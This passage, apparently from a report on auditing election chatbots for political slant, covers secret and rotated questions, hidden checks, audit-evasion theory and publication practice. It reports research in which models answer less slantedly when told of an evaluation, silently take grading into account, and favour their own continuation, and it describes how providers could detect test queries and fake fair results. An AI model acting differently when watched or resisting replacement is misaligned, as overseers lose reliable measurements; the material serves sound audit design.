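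When somebody reports an error in a chatbot's answer, the company should correct it, since voters who ask the same question benefit. The correction is misleading only when a later test reuses that question and counts the new answer as evidence of how the chatbot answers all the others.

### Tuning to the questions and spotting the tester

A company that knows the whole question set can train its model to score well on it. A company can also train on the questions by accident, because published questions and model answers become part of the web text it collects for training. No case involving a test for political slant is publicly known, but a related one occurred on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and that version ranked near the top. Meta released a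 different version for download.

Special treatment for testers is also better documented outside chatbots. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements, which Japanese regulators were searching for scams. Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the advertisements that came up. The regulators saw fewer scams, but Meta had not started checking advertisements systematically.

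For language models, researchers have only shown that such evasion is possible. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest API provider could spot specially constructed test queries and send only those to the model it advertises. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, found evidence that some resellers of API access supply the wrong model. Of 28 endpoints on six platforms, 7 gave answers statistically inconsistent with the advertised model. But these resellers were not evading the test, because if they had been, they would have sent the researchers' questions to the right model.

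### Models that recognise a test

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers considerably. Betley and colleagues showed this with the giraffe question and similar ones, in which the model's estimate triggers a donation. They scored bias from 0, if the model ignored the threshold, to 1, if its estimate always triggered the good donation. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8. The researchers then repeated the test on some of the models after adding an opening sentence that said the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour.

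The sentence reduced bias in almost all of these models. For Claude Opus 4.7, bias fell almost to zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it became negative, meaning the model's estimates now tended to send money to the bad cause. The sentence may have worked partly as a reminder to be careful, but in a separate trial, adding "Don't give a biased answer" had little effect on Opus 4.7, which suggests that being told about the evaluation mattered in itself.

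Without the extra sentence, most models rarely showed clear signs of recognising the test. An AI judge checked their reasoning for explicit mentions of a test or an artificial scenario. Kimi and Qwen models mentioned one in a significant share of their answers. Many other models remarked that the user was trying to influence the estimate, but didn't call it a test.

These counts may be too low for two reasons. First, the researchers could read only summaries of the reasoning for most commercial models. When they compared summaries with full texts for Claude Opus 4.8, they found clear signs of awareness in 2.6 percent of the summaries and 5.1 percent of the full texts. Second, models may also recognise a test without writing it down. Betley and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 took account of how they would be graded in training, mostly without mentioning it in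 their reasoning.

But if the models had already silently recognised the test, telling them about it should have made no difference. The large drop is therefore good evidence that most of them had not fully recognised it, though some may have been suspicious.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models favour keeping themselves in service over a better replacement. Some models wrote that the test might be a trick and adjusted their answers, so the measured bias may be lower than their actual bias. The questions were not political, but election tests face the same risk when they use questionnaires or templates, which models can often tell apart from real users' messages.

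A tester can measure whether a model answers differently when told about a test by adding a sentence about an evaluation to a random half of the prompts. If the answers to those prompts are less slanted than the rest, the tester has good reason to make test prompts look like ordinary questions. If the slant is the same, recognizing a test probably has little effect on that model's answers to those questions.

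### Secret questions

The simplest defence against a company tuning its chatbot to the test is to publish some of the questions and keep the rest secret. Anyone can rerun the public part and criticise its wording, while the company can't train on questions it hasn't seen. If the chatbot does much better on the public part, the company may have tuned it to those questions, deliberately or not.

For that comparison to be fair, the tester should write all the questions first and assign them to the two parts at random. The tester should also run one wave before publishing anything. Suppose each part has 100 questions, asked five times each, and answers vary as in the earlier examples. In a single wave, the difference between the parts has a standard error of 0.150, so the smallest gap the test can reliably detect is about 0.42 points on the seven-point scale. If the tester instead compares how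 much each part changed after publication, the standard error falls to 0.072 and the smallest detectable gap to about 0.20, provided any other changes affect all the questions equally.

If the questions are secret, a company accused of slant can't check whether they were fair. The tester can reduce this problem by having reviewers from several parties read the questions in confidence, and by publishing them after the election. To prove that nobody has altered them in the meantime, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the file before the first wave. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even one word would produce a different code.

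Secret questions also don't stay secret for long, because the company receives each one when the tester asks it and may keep it in its logs. But the company doesn't know which of its millions of conversations belong to the test unless it identifies the tester from the wording or the account, or the tester shares the questions.

### Fresh wording and retired questions

Writing new paraphrases for each wave makes the questions harder to find in the logs, and means that fixing the response to one exact wording won't improve the score. Fang and colleagues use a similar idea to identify models. They generate new factual questions near the limit of what a model can answer correctly, where even its wrong answers are consistent, and compare the replies with the model's normal variation. In 16 comparisons of a model with itself, the method raised no false alarms.

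Debevc and colleagues found that phrasing alone can move a political score, so new wording makes waves less comparable. If the usual scores for paraphrases of the same question have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the change between two waves of 100 questions rises only from 0.051 to 0.058. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it rises to 0.087. The tester can estimate this variation by asking the old and new wordings in the same wave. Paraphrasing only some of the questions is also safer, because a fixed set remains.

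Testers can also vary the test by drawing from a very large pool of questions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, including every motion put to a vote in a given period. A tester could draw a new random sample for each wave, and parliaments keep adding motions. But voters rarely ask chatbots about the text of a motion, so the pool is better suited to testing a model's positions than its descriptions of candidates.

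A question should stop counting toward the main score once the tester publishes it as an example. The tester can keep asking it separately, alongside similar unpublished questions, to see whether any correction extends beyond the published question.

Retiring questions gradually uses up the original set. A tester who starts with 100 secret questions, then publishes and replaces 10 after each weekly wave, will have 90 questions in common from one week to the next, which is enough to measure weekly changes well. But by the eleventh wave, none of the original questions will remain, and a comparison with the first wave will be as imprecise as one between two entirely different sets of questions. Publishing two questions a week instead would leave 80 of the original questions in the eleventh wave.

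### Ordinary accounts and volunteers

Asking through ordinary accounts makes it difficult for a company to treat testers differently, because it would have to change its answers for many real users too. It also avoids a problem with testing through the API. Betley and colleagues point out that a model that receives a question without a system prompt may associate it with a training exercise. When they added the published system prompt from Anthropic's consumer product, bias fell by more than half for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the API test would have overstated the consumer product's bias for these models.

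Using undisclosed accounts makes the test somewhat less open and gives the tester somewhat less control over location, subscription and history. The tester can publish these settings but not the account names, so outsiders can't inspect the accounts.

Volunteers can help check the answers that the tester's own accounts get. Each volunteer asks a few questions, selected at random from the test, in a new chat with memory off. The tester sends the same questions from its own accounts at about the same time. If the tester consistently gets more balanced answers than the volunteers do, the company may be treating the tester's accounts differently.

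This check is slow, and volunteers may mistype questions or share more than they intended. Their accounts also differ in ways unrelated to the test. If the answers differ, the tester should repeat the questions from newly opened accounts with the same settings before suggesting that the company recognised the test.

### How many hidden checks are enough

A hidden check is a test question sent through an account that the company can't connect with the tester. Suppose special treatment affects 10 percent of the questions. One randomly chosen check has a 90 percent chance of missing the affected questions. The chance that 30 independent checks all miss them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, so the chance that at least one check will include an affected question is about 96 percent. The table gives the chance for other cases.

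| Share of questions affected | 10 checks | 30 checks | 100 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 14 |

The checks have to cover the whole test. If the company has changed only the answers about immigration, 30 checks on drug prices will find nothing. The checks also have to stay hidden. Godinot and colleagues include this in their version of the formula:

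P(detection) = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here m/n is the share of answers the company has changed, k is the number of checks, and q is the probability that the company doesn't recognise a check. If it recognises half the checks, q is 0.5, and the chance with 30 checks falls from 96 to 79 percent.

The formula assumes that the tester will notice a changed answer. A change is easy to notice if the chatbot blocks a question for ordinary users and answers it for the tester, but much harder if the answers differ only in balance, because a chatbot's answers to the same question often vary anyway.

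Suppose special treatment moves an answer by one point on the seven-point scale, and repeated answers have a standard deviation of 0.8. If the tester compares one answer from the tester's account with one from an ordinary account, the difference has a standard deviation of 1.13, which is larger than the shift. After correcting for 30 comparisons, the tester would recognise an affected question only about 1 percent of the time. The chance of catching the special treatment would be about 4 percent instead of 96.

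Asking each question 20 times through both kinds of account raises the recognition rate to about 79 percent and the overall chance to about 92 percent. That takes 1,200 answers, 600 of them from volunteers. With 200 volunteers, each would ask three questions.

### What a company can hide from a known test

Computer scientists have studied these problems mathematically, mainly for systems that make yes-or-no decisions, such as approving a loan. The auditor compares the share of approvals in two groups of applicants and checks whether the decisions look plausible.

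Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that a company can always pass such an audit if it knows what the auditor considers plausible. The auditor must accept at least one set of decisions as both fair and plausible, or no company could pass. A company that knows the auditor's standard can find such a set and submit it, even if it gives its customers different decisions.

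Keeping the auditor's reference data private helps, but often not enough. In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the audit from 100 examples to 5,000 reduced the amount a company could hide to zero in only one of the four plotted combinations of task and model, which involved recognising whether a person was smiling. Good models mostly agree about smiles, so the auditor could be strict about which answers it accepted as plausible. Political questions are more like the harder tasks, because a question about drug prices, for example, has many reasonable answers.

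Another of their results matters even more for tests of slant. If the auditor's reference decisions are perfectly fair, the auditor cannot detect a company that has faked fairness in the least noticeable way, because the faked decisions look just as the auditor expects. An election tester's reference answers are balanced by design, so comparing a chatbot's answers with them can show whether the test answers are balanced, but not whether voters get the same answers. To check that, the tester needs answers from ordinary accounts.

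Godinot and colleagues calculated the minimum number of decisions a company has to change to hide a gap between two groups. It is the size of the gap multiplied by the number of cases in the smaller group. If 400 cases are split evenly between the groups, the company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing only two decisions, which most hidden checks would miss.

One proposed remedy is to hide the test cases in a larger set. The company commits to a decision on every case in that set. The auditor then reads some of the decisions using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the company from learning which ones were read. Because the company doesn't know which decisions the auditor will read, it has to change many more of them to be reasonably sure of passing.

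One experiment used predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, and its larger set was twice the size of the test. Hiding half the racial gap took 156 changed decisions instead of 39, and the chance of detection with 20 hidden checks rose from 37 to 60 percent. But the method did little when one group was very small. In a data set where the smallest group made up 8 percent of cases, even 50 checks had less than a 3 percent chance of detecting the changes.

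The full procedure needs the company's cooperation, which a regulator could require but a newsroom could not. A newsroom can apply the same principle by asking more questions than it needs and scoring only a secretly chosen sample. The newsroom then pays for answers it never uses, and a company that changes all of the answers can still pass the test.

### From yes-or-no decisions to free text

The central result also applies to chatbots, because a company that knows the questions and scoring rules can prepare balanced answers, whether they are single words or long paragraphs. The calculations of how many answers it must change apply less well. On a scale from −3 to +3, one answer can move by at most six points, so reducing the average slant on 100 questions by 0.3 points takes at least five changes, or 30 if each answer moves by a more realistic one point. A company could also move every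 answer by 0.3 points. This would affect all the hidden checks but be too small to recognise in any one of them, so the tester would have to average the differences over all the checks.

The theory also assumes that the system always gives the same decision for the same case and that the auditor can read the decision without error. A chatbot's answers vary and an AI judge makes mistakes, so the published detection rates are too optimistic for tests of slant. Godinot and colleagues proved their main results for yes-or-no decisions, but they expect their approach to extend to numerical results as long as one answer can move the total by only a limited amount.

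Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, examined a problem closer to free text, in systems that recommend posts or videos and receive a published safety score. If two versions of the same harmful post get different scores, a platform can show the one with the better score and improve its result without reducing harm. In one of their simulations, a feed of only harmful content passed the audit this way. They propose giving all versions of a post the worst version's score. With this rule and the same limit, the simulated platform could not pass while showing any harmful content. They tested the idea only on artificial data.

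An election tester can apply the same rule to the wording of questions. If a chatbot gives balanced answers to the published version of a question but lopsided ones to an equivalent version, the tester reports the lopsided result. A company then gains nothing by improving the chatbot's answers to only one version.

However, the rule needs two precautions when answers vary. If an unslanted chatbot answers 12 versions of a question five times each, the version that looks most favourable to Alder will average almost 0.6 points in Alder's favour by chance. As with any score picked for being extreme, only new answers to that version should count.

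The tester also has to decide which versions are equivalent. "My prescriptions cost too much" is close to "drug companies charge too much", which is close to "Big Pharma is robbing us", but even a fair chatbot would answer the first and last differently. Burnat and Davidson recommend publishing how long these chains of similar versions are and how confident the reviewers were in the least certain match. If the question set is secret, the tester can publish the grouping rule before the test and the groups afterwards.

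## Publishing results that cannot easily be misused

Even a well-designed test that is hard to game can mislead people once its result is published. Most readers see one percentage in a headline, without the questions or the pass mark behind it. Three such percentages that circulated before the 2026 midterms seem to contradict one another.

### Three headline figures

Forum AI announced in May that chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", as Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported. In October, Innovating for the Public Good published a study by the consulting firm Dewey Square Group in which 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. States United's main finding was that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than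 half the time.

| | Forum AI | Innovating for the Public Good | States United |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | The months before May 2026 | October 2026 | January and February 2026 |
| Products | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok | Seven, including Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI summaries | ChatGPT (free version) and Google's AI summaries |
| Questions behind the figure | Election procedures, public opinion, Iran, the economy and AI | Voting rules, in the words of popular Google searches | Practical questions about voting and candidates in three states |
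| An answer fails if | It contains a factual error, leans to one side or uses a poor source | A fact it states is outdated or wrong | It doesn't mention the state's election website |

The figures can't be ranked, because the same answer can pass one test and fail another. If a chatbot gives the right registration deadline for Ohio but cites the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* and no official website, its answer passes the October test but fails Forum AI's and States United's. If it gives the wrong deadline but recommends the official website, its answer passes only States United's test.

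Forum AI's failure rate is so high partly because an answer has to pass all three checks. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error, so another 54 percent must have failed only on neutrality or sources. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* does not give separate rates for those two checks on election questions. Across all topics, almost a quarter of answers failed on neutrality and about 15 percent cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. Even if no answer had more than one fault, these rates and the 36 percent would add up to only about 76 percent, short of the roughly 90 percent that failed. Either election answers did much worse than average on neutrality or sources, or the source check penalised more than state-controlled outlets.

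Combining checks also compounds the judges' mistakes. Forum AI says its AI judges agreed with its experts 86 percent of the time. If an answer had to pass three checks, and each independently failed 10 percent of faultless answers, about 27 percent of faultless answers would fail overall.

The combined figure of 90 percent also obscures Forum AI's most useful evidence about slant. On election questions, all of Claude's failures with a clear direction leaned left, as did 92 percent of ChatGPT's and 90 percent of Gemini's, while 76 percent of Grok's leaned right. In one pair of prompts, one prompt stated that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT failed both by agreeing with each statement, and Grok failed both by taking the right-wing position each time. ChatGPT was accommodating the user and Grok was favouring a side, but the combined figure counts both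 as failures.

Gardner gives several figures from the October study together, which makes them harder to misread. Of the answers about voting logistics, 5.9 percent could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error, and 10.9 percent contained a clear error or a misleading claim. The announcement doesn't give the sample size, which affects how precise these figures are. For a result of 13.9 percent, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points with 400 independent answers and about 1.1 with 4,000.

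States United's result depends on what counts as directing a voter to a website. It found that ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 39.4 percent of its answers and Google's written summaries did so in 55.6 percent. Judging from its breakdown by question, about 37 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 31 percent of Google's summaries included a direct link. In early February, Google began replacing many of its summaries with lists of links. States United scored these lists zero for both mentions and links, although they contained between one and two state government links on average. A voter could therefore have received a link to the right website in an answer that counted as a failure.

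The same study found no factual errors in 402 answers, down from 6.9 percent for Google and 8.2 percent for ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025. But the second round covered different questions and fewer states, and at least 79 of the 402 answers were bare lists of links, which contain hardly any claims that could be wrong.

Comparisons within a single test are safer than comparisons between tests. Forum AI found factual errors in about 9 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 41 percent of Claude's, across all news topics. In the October study, ChatGPT was wrong or outdated on one voting question in ten and Claude on one in three. Overall error rates differed between the two tests, but ChatGPT was more accurate than Claude in both.

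### How the findings changed in the retelling

The newsletter Anchor Change turned Forum AI's figure into the headline claim that AI tools "are wrong 90% of the time", but Forum AI found no factual error in about 64 percent of the election answers. The newsletter's author disclosed being one of Forum AI's experts, so even someone close to the project could confuse a flawed answer with a wrong one.

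Forum AI also lost credit for its test when The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) attributed the findings to a "Bloomberg study". The article treated them as confirmation that chatbots had not improved since an earlier test, in which ChatGPT Search got 57 percent of 200 queries completely wrong. The earlier test had asked chatbots to identify the news articles that excerpts came from, so comparing its results with Forum AI's can't show whether chatbots improved.

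Another common distortion is to report only the worst score. The day before the midterms, Wilkins (2026) wrote in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that chatbots in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides got basic information wrong "at rates as high as 48 percent". The highest error rate reveals little about a typical chatbot, and the headline named only ChatGPT. Short summaries can be accurate, though. Nix (2026) wrote in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* that nearly a third of the voting answers in ISD's test were "incomplete or outdated", so readers could see that most of the faults were not invented facts.

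Testers sometimes distort their own evidence too. States United asked Google's AI why it had switched to lists of links, and the chatbot gave several reasons, including making AI search easier to monetise. In its conclusion, States United treats the chatbot's answer as Google's own description of the change, when it should have asked the company.

Politicians have used old results as if they were current. On 7 July 2026, Representatives Michael Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked four federal agencies to protect the midterms from AI risks. Their letter (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026) says that "following the 2024 election cycle" researchers found more than a third of AI answers harmful or incomplete and 13 percent biased. The percentages match the expert panel's results, but the date is wrong. An Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024) on 27 February 2024 says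 the panel had met in January, about nine months before that year's election.

The letter doesn't name the models, which companies had replaced long before July 2026. It also uses the 13 percent figure in an argument about political neutrality, although it doesn't measure partisan slant. Lawler and Gottheimer may be right that the agencies should prepare for AI-related risks, but these results don't show how the chatbots of 2026 treated either party.

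Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, relied on much weaker evidence in July 2025. He demanded internal records from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after chatbots put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft's chatbot reportedly refused to rank anyone. Every ranking puts someone last, and Bailey assumed that the right order was a matter of fact.

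### Money and other interests

Campbell Brown, chief executive of the AI evaluation startup Forum AI, told Bloomberg that AI companies are "essentially grading their own homework" and that outside companies need to do the evaluations. The argument is sound, but it also favours her firm, which would probably attract less interest if it found that chatbots were doing well. NewsGuard has a similar interest because it sells ratings of news sites.

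Nonprofits have interests too. The October study came from a firm founded by Democratic strategists. Its questions about attacks on candidates covered only Democrats, so it can't show how chatbots handle attacks on Republicans. In *Page Gardner and Tim Chambers Talk AI in the Midterms*, Gardner and Chambers (2026) say that the final report, based on 312,734 answers, and an earlier one on candidates' websites gave them "clear strategic guidance". Knowing which sources chatbots cite is useful to anyone who wants to influence the answers. These interests don't make the error rates wrong, but readers should know about them.

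States United recommends that other companies consider a banner like Claude's, which promotes a Democracy Works service. States United also published its report *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) with Democracy Works. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small. The newsletter Anchor Change, for instance, discloses that its author sits on Democracy Works' board.

Conservative critics who regard such groups as partisan have some good evidence. States United lists its own election website among trustworthy sources and puts the conservative group Turning Point USA in its "Mixed and Unreliable" category, which also includes Reddit and YouTube. Anyone who disagrees with this classification can fairly question States United's finding that sources in that category made up 7.6 percent of the links. But the objection doesn't apply to the result on how often chatbots mentioned official websites,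 which doesn't depend on the classification.

A tester can respond to accusations of partisanship by asking a critic from the other side to approve the list of sources before anyone collects answers. Publishing the results with and without the disputed sources also helps, since readers can then see whether those sources change the findings.

Free access from AI companies creates a different conflict. The researchers who ran near-daily tests during the 2024 campaign used credits from two of the companies they were testing. Credits let small teams run larger tests, but a team that hopes to receive more next year has a reason to soften its criticism. Testers should publish the amount each company gave and state that the company had no control over the questions, the analysis or the timing. It is safer still if they pay for the main test themselves and use credits only for additional work.

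### Pressure from governments and courts

Testers also face pressure from governments. In April 2025, the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for research on misinformation. That December, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, whom it accused of working to censor Americans. Four of the five led groups that study or campaign against online hate and disinformation. NewsGuard sued the Federal Trade Commission in February 2026, arguing that the agency was using its powers to punish the company for its ratings.

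The officials behind these actions say they are protecting free speech from organisations that steer advertisers and platforms away from conservative views. People can reasonably ask who funds such groups and whether they apply their standards evenly. But investigating or banning researchers goes well beyond criticising their methods, and when a government does this, other researchers may avoid any finding that could anger the party in power. Tests of political slant are at greater risk because every result is unwelcome to somebody.

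A tester can prepare for legal challenges by getting legal advice and insurance before the first wave of tests. It can also keep volunteers' names separate from their answers and delete the names as soon as possible, because a court or an attorney general can't obtain records that no longer exist. However, the tester must stop deleting them once it expects a lawsuit or official demand. Several organisations can also run the test together, so that stopping one of them doesn't end the project.

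### Partners who secretly work for a company

A weakness of joint tests is that one partner may be secretly helping the company. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in audits where each partner keeps its questions private and shares only totals. In one simulation, 20 honest auditors measured whether a model flagged comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic at different rates. The true difference was about 23 percentage points, but adding two auditors who invented their totals was enough to make the model look fair.

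The same trick would work in an election test. Suppose 20 newsrooms each make 50 requests on behalf of Alder and 50 on behalf of Brandt. The chatbot refuses 200 of the 1,000 requests for Alder (20 percent) and 100 of the 1,000 for Brandt (10 percent). Another newsroom, secretly working for the company, then reports 500 requests for Brandt that it never made, with 200 refusals. Brandt's refusal rate rises to 300 out of 1,500, or 20 percent, the same as Alder's.

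Biswas and colleagues propose collecting results in rounds, with a fixed number of questions per auditor in each round. An honest auditor's totals should stay fairly consistent from round to round, while a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its totals to cancel out everyone else's. The other auditors give less weight to any auditor whose reports don't match its earlier ones. In the experiments, no very or moderately unfair model passed as fair under this method, even when 49 percent of the auditors were cheating. The method worked less well for models close to the limit of fairness, where a small error can change the verdict.

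The method assumes that cheating partners don't coordinate. A company that recruited two partners would probably coordinate them, so election testers shouldn't rely on the method alone. Biswas and colleagues designed their system for sensitive questions, such as those containing patients' records, but questions about Alder and Brandt contain nothing private. Partners can therefore use a simpler method, sharing complete answers with screenshots and each repeating a random sample of the others' questions. A partner could forge screenshots, but if it invents many results, the others will probably catch it when they can't reproduce them.

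### A publication protocol

Most of the distortions described so far are easier to prevent than to correct. The first step, before collecting any answers, is to deposit a plan with a public registry that records the date. For the race between Alder and Brandt, the plan specifies the chatbots, the versions of the question, the number of repeats, the baseline, the scoring rules and the smallest slant the test should detect. If the tester later changes anything, the original plan stays public, with a dated note explaining the change.

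Registration is useful even when the researchers have a stake in the result, because it limits their freedom to choose a flattering measure afterwards. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a registered experiment in which a team tested an AI voter guide it had built, with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Participants rated the guide accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Even in a registered study, these ratings measure only participants' impressions, so a headline saying that the guide was unbiased would be wrong.

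**Deciding in advance what to report.** The plan should contain the final report's tables with the numbers left blank, so that the tester has to fill in every row whatever the results. One table might show each chatbot's average slant, along with its refusals and factual errors for each party. If the plan names average slant as the main result, the tester can't headline whichever other figure is most alarming. A combined failure rate like Forum AI's should appear only alongside the figures it combines.

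The plan should also limit the wording of the conclusions. Testers can use a slant score to say that answers tilted, but they need the stronger evidence described earlier to say who caused the tilt.

Before publication, at least two people outside the project should receive the full data, including the secret questions, and agree in writing to keep them confidential. They should come from different political backgrounds, and at least one should know statistics. They should recalculate the headline figures from the raw answers and read a random sample of the scores. The tester should publish their names and any remaining disagreement.

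A recent polling scandal shows how much an outsider can discover from raw data. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) recounts that Wedgewood Polls gave its data to FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages polls, on 15 October. FiftyPlusOne investigated and asked the firm for comment, and on 20 October Wedgewood admitted fabricating results. Major news organisations had already included its polls in their averages, and chatbots had used them in answers about 15 midterm races.

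Companies should also get a chance to reply before publication. For an ordinary finding about slant, five working days is enough. The tester sends the draft claims, the settings and a few complete examples, but not the secret questions. The company can point out mistakes and add a response, but it can't veto the report. The tester should grant more time only if the company identifies a specific fact that needs checking.

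Companies' replies can improve a report. If AlgorithmWatch had received Google's objection about the API before publishing, it could have avoided presenting those results as what ordinary Gemini users saw. In response to Forum AI's results, Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data, while the other three companies didn't comment for Bloomberg's story. A tester who has agreed in advance on who may see the data, and when, can answer a request like Anthropic's immediately.

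A report on a test of six chatbots should include all six, even if only one favoured Alder, and describe results that show no clear slant just as prominently. It should also score each chatbot separately, because voters use particular products and an average gives a company no credit for a good record. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends leaving individual scores out of its regular audits because the chatbots all share the same weaknesses. That may be true, but NewsGuard's September audit of partisan sites did give a figure for each chatbot.

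Good news also belongs in the headline or first paragraph. The opening summary of the States United Democracy Center's announcement mentions "improvements" but gives a figure only for the official websites. It could have added that factual errors fell to zero in the second round, and noted that the rounds weren't strictly comparable.

A reader who sees "0.15 points toward Alder" needs to know whether the true slant could plausibly be zero. The tester should put the confidence interval in the same sentence as the figure, because journalists rarely copy one from an appendix. That sentence should also give the number of separate questions. Even a result of zero needs an interval, because if 402 independent answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.9 percent.

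Testers should label every figure with the test dates, the product and the version of the question set. A label such as "ChatGPT, free version, 12 to 18 October 2026, question set 2" is short, and it would have made the mistake in the congressional letter much less likely. Testers should also put a notice on the report's web page when a newer wave of testing replaces the results or the company withdraws the model.

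*LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, 2026) is a good model from another field. The report has a version number and a month, and it comes with the articles, prompts, model outputs and scoring code. A separate section explains why later scores may change, for example because the benchmark adds new articles, improves its prompts or tests newer models. Without such an explanation, readers may mistake a change in the test for a change in the chatbots.

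When the tester finds a mistake, they should state at the top of the corrected report what was wrong, what the right figure is and whether the conclusion changes. They should keep the old version available with a warning, so that anyone who cited it can see what happened. They should also write to the journalists and officials who used the wrong figure.

The same duty applies when somebody misquotes an accurate report. A tester should publish a short list of what the results don't show, which makes it easier to ask for a correction. Forum AI could have begun its list by stating that 90 percent is not an error rate.

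### Releasing results close to a vote

A tester who decides when to publish after seeing the results can be accused of helping one side. The safest approach is to announce the release dates before the first wave and keep to them whatever the results. The last regular release should come about two weeks before election day, or before early voting starts if many people vote early. That leaves time for companies and other researchers to check the findings and for voters to hear their response.

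After that date, the tester continues collecting answers but holds the routine results until after the vote. This means that if a chatbot develops a large slant in the last week, some voters will use it without being warned. The plan should therefore allow an emergency release when the slant exceeds a limit set in advance, a second run with new answers confirms it, and an outside checker agrees. Reports of a small or doubtful slant can wait, because a false accusation the day before an election can't be corrected in time.

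Errors about voting procedures need a faster response, since a single wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. The tester should first report these errors privately to the company, because it can correct the answer for all its users, while an early news story may spread the false information. The table lists suggested ways to handle different findings.

| Finding | Who hears first | When to publish |
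|---|---|---|
| A wrong deadline or polling place that appears repeatedly | The company and the election office, immediately | Once the company has corrected it, or after 24 hours |
| A filter that blocks questions about only one party's candidates | The company, the same day | After 48 hours, with any response |
| A moderate average slant | The company, five working days ahead | On the next scheduled date |
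| Fabricated material that is already public knowledge | The company and the public together | As soon as the tester has confirmed that chatbots use it |

If people are voting that day based on a wrong answer, the tester shouldn't wait 24 hours. The election office can issue a correction immediately, and the tester can publicise the right information without repeating the chatbot's mistake. The Wedgewood polls belong in the last row. Innovating for the Public Good published its findings two days after the firm's confession and 12 days before the election. The fabrication was already in the news, so there was no reason to keep the problem quiet.

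All of this depends on knowing whom to call. Bode and Groome describe research by Isabel Linzer and Lia Merivaki that found a growing need for election administrators, AI companies and civil society groups to coordinate. Before the campaign, a tester should collect emergency contacts at each company and election office and send each one a test message, because a general customer-service address is of little use on the weekend before a vote.

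### One result, two headlines

Suppose a tester asks an invented chatbot, Beacon, 100 questions five times each in October. The average slant is 0.15 points toward Democrats on the seven-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.36 points toward Democrats to 0.06 toward Republicans. The question about drug prices produces one of the most lopsided scores, so the tester asks it another 40 times. Alder gets the more favourable treatment in 32 of the new answers, or 80 percent, with an interval from 65 to 90 percent.

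A misleading headline would be "AI chatbot Beacon sides with Democrats 80 percent of the time". It applies the result for one question to everything Beacon says about politics and omits the overall finding of no clear slant. It also has no date, so a campaign could use it for years.

An accurate headline would be "Beacon favoured Alder on drug prices in October test, but showed no clear overall lean". The story's first sentence should add that Beacon favoured Alder in 32 of 40 answers to the drug-price question, and that the 100-question test was too small to rule out a modest overall lean toward Democrats.
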